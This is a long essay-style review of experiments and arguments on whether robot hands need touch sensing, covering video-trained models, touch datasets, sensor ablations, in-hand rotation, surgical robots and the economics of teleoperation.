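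The model did much worse on unfamiliar video. In one test dataset, about half of the hand points it marked as touching something were correct, and it missed more than half of the real contacts. In another, only 30% of the marked points were correct. The model also estimates only the force pressing straight into the skin, not the sideways force that makes things slip.

Cameras are least useful when something blocks the view. One reader pointed out that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that a system without touch cannot reach into a bag's inside pocket, recognise the objects there and pull out the right one. Reaching a plug behind a cabinet poses the same problem.

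Other sensors might substitute for skin. Human drivers rely on their eyes, while many self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. When a reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and accelerometers for robots, Brooks replied that he had no objection to them and was criticising only the plan to rely on ordinary colour cameras. He expects some future humanoids to have eyes in their hands.

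Lidar can measure distance from anywhere with a clear view, but the force between a thumb and a plug is harder to measure from outside. A good substitute for skin therefore probably has to sit along the path of the force, such as in a finger joint, a motor or the wrist. Motor current is the cheapest signal, but friction distorts it in cable-driven fingers. Brooks thinks some of the sensing has to be in the skin.

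Soft materials can also reduce the need for sensing. A robotics researcher who signed his comment "Oliver" wrote that his group's soft hand handles objects robustly without any sensors, because the material gives way where needed. He was also impressed that the woman with numb fingertips took only about 20 seconds to find a new way to light her match. He still agreed with Brooks that dexterity will ultimately need sensing.

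The best evidence for video comes from Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*. They trained a robot model on 20,854 hours of first-person video with no touch readings, using software to estimate how the wrists and fingers moved. They then gave it 100 robot demonstrations for each of four tasks and 20 for a fifth. The tasks were rolling up a shirt, taking a single card from a deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, without levelling off.

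That is a gain of about 0.095 per doubling. If that rate held, a perfect score on these five tasks would take about three more doublings, or roughly 170,000 hours of video. A hundred people could record that in a year of full-time work. Progress would probably slow before then, and five tasks are a small part of what hands do. The robot also learned from demonstrations on its own body and had cameras on its wrists facing its palms, so the result doesn't depend on head-camera video alone. Still, it makes Brooks's claim to one reader, that current approaches won't be able to learn dexterous tasks at all, even slowly, look too strong.

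### Plans and corrections

Brooks also thinks robots may be learning the wrong thing. Robot learning usually aims for a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to current actions. People seem to follow a plan instead, such as taking out a match, turning it round and striking it, and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. On this view, a robot would have to learn both the plans and the adjustments.

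This depends partly on definitions. A policy that takes the instruction and the recent past as inputs can keep track of where it is in a plan. Many current robot models also produce a short sequence of movements at a time rather than a single reaction.

T-Rex comes fairly close to what Brooks asked for. A slow part of the model uses the cameras and the instruction to plan the next 16 movements, and a fast part revises the plan every four movements using the latest touch readings. On six tasks, this modestly raised average success, from 60% for a version in which both parts ran at the same rate to 65%. Sixteen movements is still a very short plan. Niu and colleagues suggest that long tasks with tight tolerances may also require the robot to learn from its own attempts.

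### How much touch data exists

A camera can record a hand from across the room, but a touch sensor has to be where the contact happens, so it wears out, shifts out of place and needs calibration. Recordings of touch are therefore much scarcer than video.

For *TouchScale*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 500 hours of touch data from about 20 people wearing pressure-sensing gloves. This is the largest collection in their comparison of human touch datasets. The eight earlier collections whose length they give total about 129 hours, including 20 hours from *TouchAnything* (2026). Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoDex*, used Apple headsets to record 829 hours of video with finger tracking but no touch data.

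| Source | Hours | Touch recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 | None |
| Hoque and colleagues | 829 | None |
| Li and colleagues | 500 | Pressure at 880 points on each hand |
| Niu and colleagues | 100 | Force and deformation at a robot's fingertips |
| *TouchAnything* | 20 | Pressure on a 16 × 16 grid on each palm |

The largest video collection here is about 40 times as long as the largest touch collection, but the touch collection's 500 hours came from only 20 people, or 25 hours each. A thousand people each recording four hours a day would produce 20,000 hours in a five-day week, about as much as the largest video collection. The special economic zones in AI 2027 would have far more workers than that, many of them already wearing augmented-reality glasses, and the AI could ask them to wear touch-recording gloves too.

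Recording the right aspects of touch would be harder. None of the collections Li and colleagues compare reports measuring sideways force. Human hands also differ from robot hands in shape, and gloves have their sensors in different places. Even two robot sensors of the same type can give different readings, because their calibration drifts. Engineers who change the fingertip may therefore have to collect some of the data again.

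A wearable device can avoid part of this mismatch by recording with the robot's own hand. Brooks discusses one from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, which holds a robot hand parallel to the wearer's hand and about 10 centimetres away. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, and touch sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. Brooks first wrote that the device reproduces these contacts on the wearer's skin, but later corrected this to say that the wearer feels only forces at the joints. The recordings therefore show a person working with much less touch than usual.

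In *DexUMI*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an exoskeleton that lets wearers feel contact directly, and edited the recorded video to replace the human hand with a robot hand. Robots trained on these recordings succeeded in 86% of attempts on average across two types of hand. The exoskeleton in *DexEXO* (2026) moves a motorless copy of a robot hand, while an iPhone on the wrist tracks its position. *GEX* (2025) describes a force-feedback glove and a matching robot hand that cost only about $600 each to build.

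Simulation could supply touch data without anyone wearing sensors, but Zhang and colleagues report that a gap between simulation and reality still affects models trained on simulated forces. Whether an object slips can depend on small differences in friction, softness and shape. Even the superintelligent AI in AI 2027 would need measurements of real contacts to check its simulations.

### Is touch data scarce, or all robot data?

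Robots may lack dexterity because they lack training data of every kind, not only touch data. Hoque and colleagues point out that dexterous manipulation has no internet-scale dataset comparable to those for text and images.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that as of August 2025 the largest manipulation models used about 1% of the training compute of the largest AI models in other fields. That figure includes the compute used to train any language and vision models inside the robot models. The largest training run specifically for robotics used about 10²³ operations, roughly 1/2,000 of the 2.2 × 10²⁶ given by the trend for frontier models. Epoch collected 26 models tested on real robots and fitted its trend for manipulation models to the 14 that were among the largest of their time.

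Many of the best robot models come from companies that train much larger models for other purposes. Epoch AI therefore thinks the robot teams could get more compute but can't yet use it well. Based on public talks and correspondence with robotics experts, it identifies scarce data as a key constraint and says hardware may also play a role. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, thinks the data constraint could ease quickly as companies deploy more robots and simulation improves. Companies are already trying several ways to address the data shortage. According to another Epoch AI report, 1X builds on models that generate video, Skild AI uses massive simulations of many kinds of robot, and Generalist AI uses large collections of real robot data.

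A Substack post by ameliakmichael gives another reason robot models have stayed small. Modest language-and-vision models already understand instructions well enough for robots, so robotics companies mostly scale up their own models on their own data. As a result, progress in robotics depends only loosely on progress in frontier AI.

The compute gap doesn't show whether touch is the main shortage, since a company would have spare compute whether it lacked touch data or data in general. Niu and colleagues' comparison of training methods is more useful. With neither human video nor their 100 hours of robot practice, average success on six tasks was 18%. Adding only the 22,889 hours of video raised it to 45%, adding only the robot practice raised it to 34%, and adding both raised it to 65%. The robot practice included camera images and joint positions as well as touch, so the improvement from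 it isn't all due to touch.

Li and colleagues' robot results are similarly ambiguous. Training on their 500 hours of data raised average success on four tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%, but they did not test training on the same video without the touch readings. Using all of the data instead of a fifth of it nearly doubled success, from 30% to 57.5%, yet the accuracy of the model's touch predictions rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%. The extra video may have contributed much of the gain. Overall, a general shortage of data seems at least as important as the shortage of touch data, and fairly small amounts of touch data may be useful once a model has learned from a lot of video.

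### Where the ten years come from

Brooks predicts that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He bases this number on what he calls his third law of robotics rather than on his argument about touch. The law is a rule of thumb about how long robots take to get from laboratory demonstrations to reliable products. It reflects the pace of human engineers, and AI 2027 assumes much faster engineers, although they too would have to wait for parts, tests and recordings.

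Brooks also judges humanoids by their makers' promise that they will take over human jobs without any change to how the work is done. In AI 2027, the AI designs new factories along with the robots, so it can leave out many of the tasks that require feeling around in a space the robot can't see.

Brooks's argument is a good reason to doubt that robots trained only on video will manage jobs in which the hand hides the contact from the camera. It is a much weaker reason to expect a delay of decades, because companies can start recording touch whenever they choose. Among the human touch collections that Li and colleagues list with a length, the largest available when Brooks published his essay was 16 hours long, and their own, a year later, was 500 hours long.

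## Controlled robot experiments with and without touch

Robots trained on touch recordings usually also get more video and more practice, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from touch. Researchers can isolate the effect of touch with an ablation. They train one robot's software twice on the same task and demonstrations, once with the touch readings and once without, and compare how often each version succeeds.

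The measured benefit of touch depends on how researchers remove it. Training a second version of the robot without touch shows how well it can do the job by other means. Training a robot with touch and then feeding it blank readings during the test shows how much it had come to depend on touch, and usually causes a larger drop in performance. *FELT* (2026) reports both comparisons for a robot that did four jobs, such as inserting a tube and wiping with an eraser, 20 times each. It succeeded in 62.5% of attempts with touch, 45% when trained without touch, and 36% when trained with touch but tested with blank readings. The woman who handled matches with numb fingertips was like the robot given blank readings. Ian Waterman, who had years to relearn his movements, was closer to the robot trained without touch.

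### Hidden contacts and tight fits

*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026), from the Toyota Research Institute, provides the cleanest comparison. The researchers fitted a robot arm's gripper with two cheap pressure pads, each with 512 sensing points, and recorded about 200 successful demonstrations per task. For three tasks, they trained four versions: one with both touch and a wrist camera, one with each alone, and one with neither. All four could see the scene through other cameras, and each made 60 attempts.

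| Task | Other cameras only | Plus wrist camera | Plus touch | Plus both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch raised the success rate by an average of 47 percentage points when the robot had no wrist camera, and by 19 when it had one. A study without a wrist camera can therefore make touch look more than twice as valuable. With 60 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so we can't tell from the table whether touch works better with or without a wrist camera.

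The pads are pressure arrays, like those in mass-produced humanoids, and took about 99 readings a second. A robot evidently doesn't need anything like human skin to benefit from touch.

In the whiteboard task, touch mainly helped the robot pick up the eraser. When the robot had a wrist camera, it picked up the eraser 42 times with touch and 31 times without. Once it was holding the eraser, it wiped the board successfully about 90% of the time with or without touch.

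*Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) tested force/torque sensing at the wrist instead of touch at the fingertips. The robot ran on π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers gave it 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks and tested each version 40 times per task.

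Before adding force, the Stanford team changed how they trained π0.5. The model produces a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Standard training includes few examples of the last steps, when the movement needs only a tiny correction. The team made those examples about six times as common.

| Task | π0.5 | Changed training | Changed training plus force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
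| Inserting a plug | 30% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Inserting a USB connector | 37.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Inserting a key to the right depth | 15% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Pressing a button until it locks | 12.5% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Erasing a board | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Average | 39% | 56% | 66% |

The changed training accounts for 17 of the 27 points of improvement and needed no new sensor or data. Some of what looks like a lack of touch in robots is therefore a software problem, the kind AI 2027's superintelligence should solve fastest.

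Force readings clearly helped with the key and the button, where the cameras couldn't show when to stop. The team had demonstrated the key task with keys that looked identical but had different lengths. When they retrained the model with random numbers in place of the force readings, success fell from 60% to 5% on the key and from 75% to 17.5% on the button. On the plug it fell from 57.5% to 40%, which could be chance. The model erased the board well without force readings because the arm's controller made the arm behave like a spring, which kept the eraser pressed against the surface.

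An earlier design did poorly in the same test. *ForceVLA* (2025) describes a way to feed wrist forces into π0, the predecessor of π0.5. When Parés-Morlans and colleagues rebuilt the design on π0.5, it averaged 40.5%, compared with 39% for π0.5 without force input.

The Stanford method, running on the older π0, had the highest success rate with a plug in either study, at 70%. Touch and force clearly help robots with plugs, but a factory could hardly use a robot that fails 30% of the time.

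### Why a touch sensor can go unused

Adding a touch sensor sometimes doesn't improve a robot's performance, or makes it worse. *TacInno* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because much of what the sensor measures is predictable from the robot's camera images and commands. For example, the soft gel in a gripper's fingertip flattens when the gripper closes on a can, which the robot could predict without touch. Across six simulated tasks, the paper estimates that only 37% of the change in the touch readings was information the robot couldn't have got from its cameras and commands. A model that learns from all of the readings therefore mostly learns the predictable part.

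The tests used a real arm with a camera-based touch sensor and included 50 attempts per task. In the last column, the model also had to predict the part of the touch signal that cameras and commands don't explain.

| Task | No touch | Touch, ordinary training | Touch, with the prediction task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiping a board | 62% | 62% | 88% |
| Inserting a plug | 14% | 22% | 38% |
| Standing a can upright | 52% | 50% | 74% |
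| Unscrewing a cap | 78% | 56% | 82% |
| Average | 51.5% | 47.5% | 70.5% |

The sensor did not help on average with ordinary training, and it made the robot worse at unscrewing caps. When the training was better, the same sensor improved performance by 19 points.

Li, Lou and colleagues also fed blank touch readings to four existing touch-equipped models in simulation. On two lifting tasks, three of the four kept most of their success, and one of those three did better on one task with blank readings. A robot with touch sensors can therefore outperform other robots while hardly using those sensors. By contrast, the success rate of the researchers' own model at lifting a can fell from 88% to 0%.

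*ForeTac-VLA* (2026) reports similar results from 20 attempts at each of four tasks. Simply adding touch readings to the model's other inputs raised average success from 58.75% to 68.75%. Better ways of combining touch with vision, plus training to forecast touch, raised it to 95%. In both studies, how the software used touch affected success at least as much as whether the robot had it.

A robot may not even need its touch sensors after training. *UniTacVLA* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict touch and remained competitive when it ran without real touch readings. If this holds more widely, a modest number of robots with good touch sensors in their fingertips could supply training data for many robots without them. That would reduce the need to manufacture millions of durable sensors, though a robot relying on predicted touch can't detect a slip that its other sensors miss.

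### Slip, weight and soft objects

A gripper that stands up a can lying on its side has to hold it firmly enough to lift it but loosely enough to let it swing. In simulation, Li, Lou and colleagues measured 25% success on this task without touch and 88% with it, over 100 attempts each. On a similar task with a bottle, touch raised success from 26% to 78%. With a real can, touch added only 22 percentage points, because the robot without touch did much better than in simulation.

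A robot handling soft objects can also squash them. *SoftVTBench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot picking up and placing soft things such as baked goods, and measured how far each one deformed. In familiar conditions, up to 24% of a model's successes involved squeezing the object too hard, and touch gave mixed results. When the experimenters changed the lighting, weight or stiffness, the versions with touch completed the task more often in all six comparisons, and completed it without squeezing too hard more often in five. This makes sense because a robot can memorise a suitable grip for a familiar bun but has to sense when a new one is softer.

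Jing and colleagues also warn that some apparent gains from touch could come from finer control of the gripper. A gripper that can only open or close will crush a bun even with good touch sensors, and being able to stop halfway may be enough to prevent this with little touch sensing.

### Turning objects in the hand

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a robot needs touch to turn an object in its fingers. OpenAI's early cube-turning hand tracked the cube with cameras. According to *Learning tactile perception from high-bandwidth single-point sensing* (2026), OpenAI noted with surprise that "tactile sensing is not necessary to manipulate real-world objects". In 2023, Yin and colleagues rotated objects using cheap touch sensors and no cameras.

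Two recent studies with real hands seem to contradict each other. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), the research group ByteDance Seed trained a five-fingered hand in simulation and tested each version ten times on the real hand. The hand averaged 25 successful turns in a row with 120 pressure-sensing points on each fingertip, compared with 1.1 without any contact readings.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer*, controlled a cable-driven hand using only its joint angles and the commands sent to it, without touch sensors or cameras. The hand turned a 55-millimetre cube almost 12 times a minute without dropping it. Proprioception serves as a crude sense of touch here. If a finger stops short of its commanded position, something is in the way, and how far short it stops depends on the object's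 size and weight.

Differences in software quality may explain part of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues trained their model to estimate the cube's position as a side task. When a version with motor encoders was trained without this side task, the hand dropped the cube about five times a minute. A team that stopped there could easily have concluded that the task requires touch. Similarly, in *Closing the Reality Gap*, ByteDance Seed kept all the touch readings but described the object's orientation with quaternions, a different mathematical notation. The average fell from 25 turns to 2.9, almost as large a drop as when touch was removed altogether.

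The cube task also left room for error, because the hand faced upwards and the palm could catch the cube. In simulation, the model's estimate of the cube's position was off by about 14 millimetres, an error small enough to keep a cube spinning but far too large to insert a plug.

Yao and colleagues also tested the cable problem directly by comparing sensors in the finger joints with encoders on the motors. Joint sensors raised the best speed from 9.3 to 11.8 turns a minute. Averaged over four versions of the software, they raised the speed only from 8.7 to 9.3, but all the turns went in the right direction, compared with 85% with motor encoders. The team ran only three one-minute trials per version, so the speeds are rough. Still, the experiment suggests that poor joint sensing in fingers is a handicap that 16 small magnetic sensors can fix.

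Even very simple touch sensing seems to help robot hands a lot when they turn objects. *Tactile In-Hand Object Rotation* (2026) reports that adding touch to joint sensing increased rotation by 95% for a hand with a human-like finger layout and by 67% for a symmetrical one. Sensors that registered only whether there was contact provided roughly 70 to 75% of those gains. With full touch, the human-like hand also pressed with 24% less force, much as people grip more lightly when they can feel their fingers. *Tactile Genesis* (2026) compared types of touch sensor on three simulated tasks, including one with a screwdriver. Joint sensing alone performed worst on all three, and the placement of the touch sensors mattered more than their type.

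### Folding, picking and placing

Robots can do many other jobs with cameras alone. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, had robots put a pen in a holder, lift a bottle, put a lid on a cup, fold a shirt and fetch a bottle from a refrigerator. None of the models had touch input. Under familiar conditions, the robots succeeded in 90 to 100% of 30 attempts at each task. Learning to fold the shirt took about 10,000 demonstrations.

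At Toyota, the robot placed a rigid block in 15 of 25 attempts both with and without touch. In *τ* (2026), removing the touch module cut success on four complete tasks from 71% to 29%, but the robot still grasped and picked up the object every time. It failed in the later stages, which needed precise contact. In a simulated grasping test, *The Role of Tactile Sensing for Learning Reach and Grasp* (2025) found no benefit from touch when the software was given the object's exact position. Real robots never have an exact position, but better cameras and vision models make their estimates more accurate.

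Zhao and colleagues mainly studied proprioception and found that models often do better without it. They trained one version with the arm's position as an input and one without, both on a table 80 centimetres high. At that height, both versions put the pen in its holder every time. On tables 72 or 90 centimetres high, the version with position input failed all 60 attempts, while the version without it succeeded in 59. Across the picking and placing tasks, removing the input raised average success at new heights from 0% to 85%.

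The model had memorised where the arm should go instead of learning to look for the holder. When the experimenters corrected the position reading by hand for the new table height, the version with position input also succeeded every time. Training that version on more varied demonstrations, recorded at table heights from 75 to 84 centimetres, helped much less, and it succeeded only 12% of the time at new heights. Adding random errors to the height reading during training raised that to 63%, still well short of the version without position input. An overhead camera caused a similar problem. On a table 100 centimetres high, the robot always failed with that camera and always succeeded without it.

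The robot still needed its joint encoders to carry out the model's commands, such as "move two centimetres left", so this isn't evidence that robots can do without joint sensors. The model also needed a good view, and did best with two wide-angle cameras on each wrist.

Proprioception becomes more important when a camera fails. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) describes a test in which software erased most of the robot's arm from the main camera's picture. The robot-control model π0.5 succeeded 63% of the time with proprioception and 19% without it. When the software instead erased the objects from the wrist camera's picture, success was under 3% with or without proprioception. A robot can use its joint angles to work out where its arm is, but not where the objects are.

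### Whether a better model can make up for missing touch

AI 2027's robots would have much better software than any of these. The experiment that comes closest to testing this used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had the model control simulated robots in 19 tasks, after showing it excerpts from one to three demonstrations of each. In one condition it saw only ordinary camera pictures, and in the other it also saw pictures from gel cameras in the robots' fingertips.

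| Set of tasks | Best specialised robot model, with touch | Astra, cameras only | Astra, cameras and touch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniVTAC (8 tasks) | 70.9% | 76.3% | 93.8% |
| OpenViTac (11 tasks) | 68.7% | 80.6% | 81.8% |

Astra with cameras alone beat the best specialised models that had touch. Without touch, it inserted a USB plug in all ten simulated attempts, while the best specialised models succeeded in 27% of theirs. Touch still helped Astra with some hidden contacts, raising its success rate from 30% to 90% at pulling out a stuck key and from 60% to 100% at inserting a peg into a hole. Overall, touch improved Astra's performance on six tasks, made no difference on nine, and worsened it on four, including judging an object's weight.

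Touch helped much less in the OpenViTac tasks, which always add a wrist camera, than in the UniVTAC tasks, most of which provide only a fixed camera. This fits the Toyota result. Astra also found shortcuts that the task designers may not have expected. In three tasks meant to test touch, the objects had visibly different surfaces, and Astra got every answer right from the images.

The experiment was entirely in simulation, and most tasks were attempted only ten times. Astra typically took about 15 seconds to respond, much too slow to catch a slipping object. But the results suggest that better reasoning can replace some touch, because a model that detects that a plug hasn't moved can back off and try again. They also suggest that a better model benefits more from touch.

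*TacGen* (2026) suggests the opposite. A small model in a simulated picking task succeeded 25% of the time with vision alone and 98% with touch. Making the vision-only model eight times as wide and training it for twice as long closed less than 5% of the gap. But 25% is very low for picking something up, which Zhao and colleagues' robots did nearly every time with cameras alone. The experiment's vision system was probably weak, and a larger version of it isn't a good stand-in for a superintelligence.

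### How far to trust these comparisons

Many of the studies are too small to show how large an effect is. *VLA-Touch* (2025) describes touch as essential for the best performance, based on 20 attempts per task. In a task with cups, its robot succeeded nine times with touch in both planning and movement, and five times with touch only in movement. If both versions had a true success rate of 35%, a gap of four or more successes would occur by chance in about a quarter of such experiments. In a peeling task, the robot succeeded seven times with touch in planning and six times without, which the paper reports as a 14% reduction.

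Yang, Tangri and colleagues made 1,000 attempts in all, but chance could still have affected their results because they trained each version only once, and a second training run could have turned out better or worse.

Researchers also tend to choose tasks in which touch ought to help, and a team that has built a touch sensor has little reason to publish a study in which it made no difference. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review, concludes that touch improved vision-language-action models across a variety of contact-rich tasks, which are the tasks people build touch sensors for. These results are good evidence that touch helps with plugs, keys and bags, but we can't tell from them what share of factory work is similar.

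These experiments also don't show how touch affects reliability. Most of the real robots succeeded between 15% and 90% of the time at the harder tasks, and a production line would need a much higher success rate. A robot that fails at one plug in 100 and a robot that fails at one in 1,000 would usually look the same after 60 attempts. Touch could matter more at the reliability a production line needs, because the remaining failures may be mostly rare slips and jams that a camera can't see.

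The largest gap in the evidence is whether more practice can compensate for missing touch. In most of these studies the robot learned each task from 50 to 300 demonstrations, and none of them trained versions with and without touch on steadily larger amounts of real data. The closest is *The Role of Touch* (2025), in which a simulated hand practised turning objects with and without force sensing in its fingertips. The sensors made it learn about three times as fast and lengthened its runs of successes by up to 26%. If touch mostly speeds up learning, a company with enough robots or good enough simulations could make up for missing sensors with more practice, but if robots without touch still perform worse however long they practise, someone will have to build the sensors.

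## What human operators can do through a robot's body

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot's body from a distance, drawing on decades of practice with their own hands. This lets researchers test the body separately from the software. If a skilled operator who sees only through the robot's cameras can push in a plug, the motors, joints and sensors are good enough for the job, and a robot that can't do it alone lacks adequate control. If the operator fails too, better AI may not help on that hardware.

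In AI 2027, the superintelligence could fix poor control much faster than it could replace poor hands.

### Surgery without feeling

The largest test of this kind is surgery with the da Vinci robot. The surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controllers, and small instruments inside the patient copy the movements. Intuitive, the manufacturer, reports more than 3.1 million operations in 2025 and over 20 million patients in all in *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). Before the latest model, the da Vinci 5, surgeons could not feel how hard the instruments were pressing. They learned to judge the force from how far the tissue stretched or dented, a skill known as "visual haptics".

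*Robot-assisted radical cystectomy vs open radical cystectomy in patients with bladder cancer* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight randomised trials with 1,024 patients. Surgeons removed the bladder either with a robot or through an open cut, where they could feel the tissue. Survival, recurrence and complications did not differ significantly between the two methods. The robotic operations took 84 minutes longer, but patients lost about 330 millilitres less blood. The trials compared whole operations, so the robot's smaller cuts and magnified view may have offset some harm from the lack of touch.

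Experiments that switch force feedback on and off isolate its effect better. *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combined the results of 56 such experiments. Feedback reduced the force people applied by 0.83 standard deviations, so the average person with feedback used less force than about 80% of people without it. It shortened completion times by the same amount and improved accuracy by more. Among experienced surgeons, though, the effects on force and time were too small to distinguish from chance. Feedback helped most with threading catheters through blood vessels, where surgeons have only a poor image to guide them.

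In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* (Servais, Rashidi and colleagues, 2024), 29 surgeons with little robotic experience used a da Vinci 5 surgical robot to stitch practice models and pig tissue. Those with force feedback applied 1.96 newtons on average, compared with 2.53 for those without it, and made half as many errors. The instruments measured only push and pull, not grip or where contact occurred, so the feedback relied on force sensing rather than touch. Some of the authors worked for Intuitive, which makes the robot.

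Experts may also press harder than they need to when they have no force feedback. Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026), in *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, studied 13 rectal cancer operations by one expert. The typical peak force on one instrument was 36 newtons without feedback and 10 with feedback at the medium setting. But the operations without feedback came first, so the force may have fallen because the surgeon was getting used to the machine.

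Surgeons can evidently do delicate work through a robot without feeling what it touches, though they probably use more force than necessary. Surgery suits a robot without touch unusually well, because the surgeon can move the camera for a clear view and the instruments have simple jaws, so the surgeon doesn't have to turn objects between robot fingers.

### How slow robot hands are

Operators of more general robots usually succeed at simple tasks, but slowly. In *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026), seven first-time operators controlled a robot hand with a phone strapped to the wrist. After two minutes of practice, all seven completed all three tasks. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026), two operators made ten attempts each at two jobs with a Unitree G1 humanoid on a working building site.

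| Task | Bare hands | Through the robot | Times slower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six pick-and-place movements (Rayyan and colleagues) | 23 s | 74 s | 3.2 |
| Pressing marked piano keys (Rayyan and colleagues) | 21 s | 76 s | 3.6 |
| Opening an egg carton and emptying it (Rayyan and colleagues) | 7 s | 19 s | 2.7 |
| Carrying a tool 4 metres to a bin (Ali Pour and colleagues) | 4 s | 72 s | 18 |
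| Painting a sheet of paper with a roller (Ali Pour and colleagues) | 47 s | 149 s | 3.2 |

The bare-hand times for the first three tasks come from a person working at demonstration pace, so the gap to normal speed is probably larger. On the building site, much of the delay in carrying the tool came from walking and getting into position. The operators delivered the tool every time but failed at four of the 20 painting attempts, mostly because the robot wasn't holding the roller firmly. The G1's hands had touch sensors, but the operators couldn't feel what the sensors measured. The motors also overheated in long sessions.

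Much of the difficulty comes from the operator's controls. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of controlling the same pair of robot arms on ten tasks, with 40 attempts at each task. The tasks included folding a towel, pouring water, taking the lids off bowls and scooping salt.

| How people did the tasks | Successes out of 400 | Average times for the ten tasks, added up |
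| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare hands | 397 | 137 s |
| Virtual reality controls | 309 | 1,465 s |
| Moving a small copy of the arms | 328 | 1,090 s |
| The same idea, with force feedback | 360 | 990 s |
| Force feedback and learned assistance | 394 | 844 s |

In the last version, software trained on earlier successes and failures made the controls harder to move when the operator was heading for a likely failure. With this help, the robot succeeded nearly as often as a person using bare hands, though it was still six times slower. Its body was therefore good enough for these tasks, and most of the failures with virtual reality controls were due to the controls. The team ran each set of 40 attempts in one block, so practice may explain some of the differences.

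Other experiments support this. In *PUPPET* (Vats, Groshev and colleagues, 2026), 30 people used the same robot to move a cylinder from a table to a shelf. They took 95 seconds with camera screens, a keyboard and a joystick, but 69 seconds in a virtual copy of the room where the robot's arm followed their own. *TypeTele* (2025) describes controls based on ready-made types of hand movement. Operators could use scissors and spray bottles with these controls, but not when the robot copied their finger movements.

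Practice also helps. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people's fourth attempt at an eye-surgery exercise took 111 seconds through a robot and 37 by hand, but the gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds with each attempt.

Operators can grasp many objects by sight alone. In *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026), operators succeeded at least 80% of the time on each of ten grasping tasks, and a dollar bill was among the easiest objects. Fitting an object into a tight space is harder. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), novices using a force-aware system picked up a peg in all 25 attempts but got it into its hole in only 13. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine operators did better on all six tasks, by 2 to 16 percentage points, when they could feel the robot's contacts. This feedback also made them 12% faster at putting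 a peg in a hole, but it slowed them down on four of the other tasks.

### Where are the remote workers?

If robot bodies were already good enough for most manual work, companies could hire people in poor countries to operate them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, sets a high bar of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed to get there, including cheap, good robots. In the debate over the paper, Sanders said that many intelligent people would gladly control robots for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them to do so, and he took this as evidence that the bodies aren't good enough.

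It is a clever argument because it needs no laboratory. But the cost of replacing one hour of a local worker's labour this way is

s × (w + c)

where s is how many times slower the robot works, w is the operator's hourly pay, and c is the hourly cost of the robot. Suppose a robot costs $60,000, lasts 6,000 working hours and needs $4 of repairs an hour. Then c is $14. With an operator on $1 an hour and a robot three times slower than bare hands, the work costs $45, and at ten times slower it costs $150. A company with local workers at $25 an hour would turn down both, even if the robot never failed.

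The operator's wage hardly matters here, since a free operator would only lower the $45 to $42. To compete, the robot would have to be less than 1.7 times slower than a person. Where local workers earn $3 an hour, this robot would be too expensive even at full human speed. So the lack of remote workers could be due to price and slowness, and the controls can cause slowness as much as the body can.

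Repairs could cost more than I have assumed. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers sturdy, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. This fault in the body supports Sanders, but it is a problem of strength and wear rather than sensing.

Distance also delays an operator's response. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel through 10,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so a signal takes at least 100 milliseconds to go from the robot to an operator that far away and back, even before adding time for video processing and human reactions. That is already slower than a person's grip reflex. The cheapest operators are therefore often too far away to catch a slipping object, while AI on board the robot would not have this transmission delay.

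A remote expert may not need a robot. In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 volunteers carried out scans either through a robot or by guiding another person who held the probe. Total times differed by only 1.8%. Where someone is available on site, instructing them avoids the need to buy a robot. In AI 2027, people also build the first factories by following instructions.

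Surgery is one field where remotely controlled robots are not rare, and this fits the cost explanation. Hospitals accept an expensive machine and a longer operation because patients lose less blood and have smaller wounds, not to save on the surgeon's wages.

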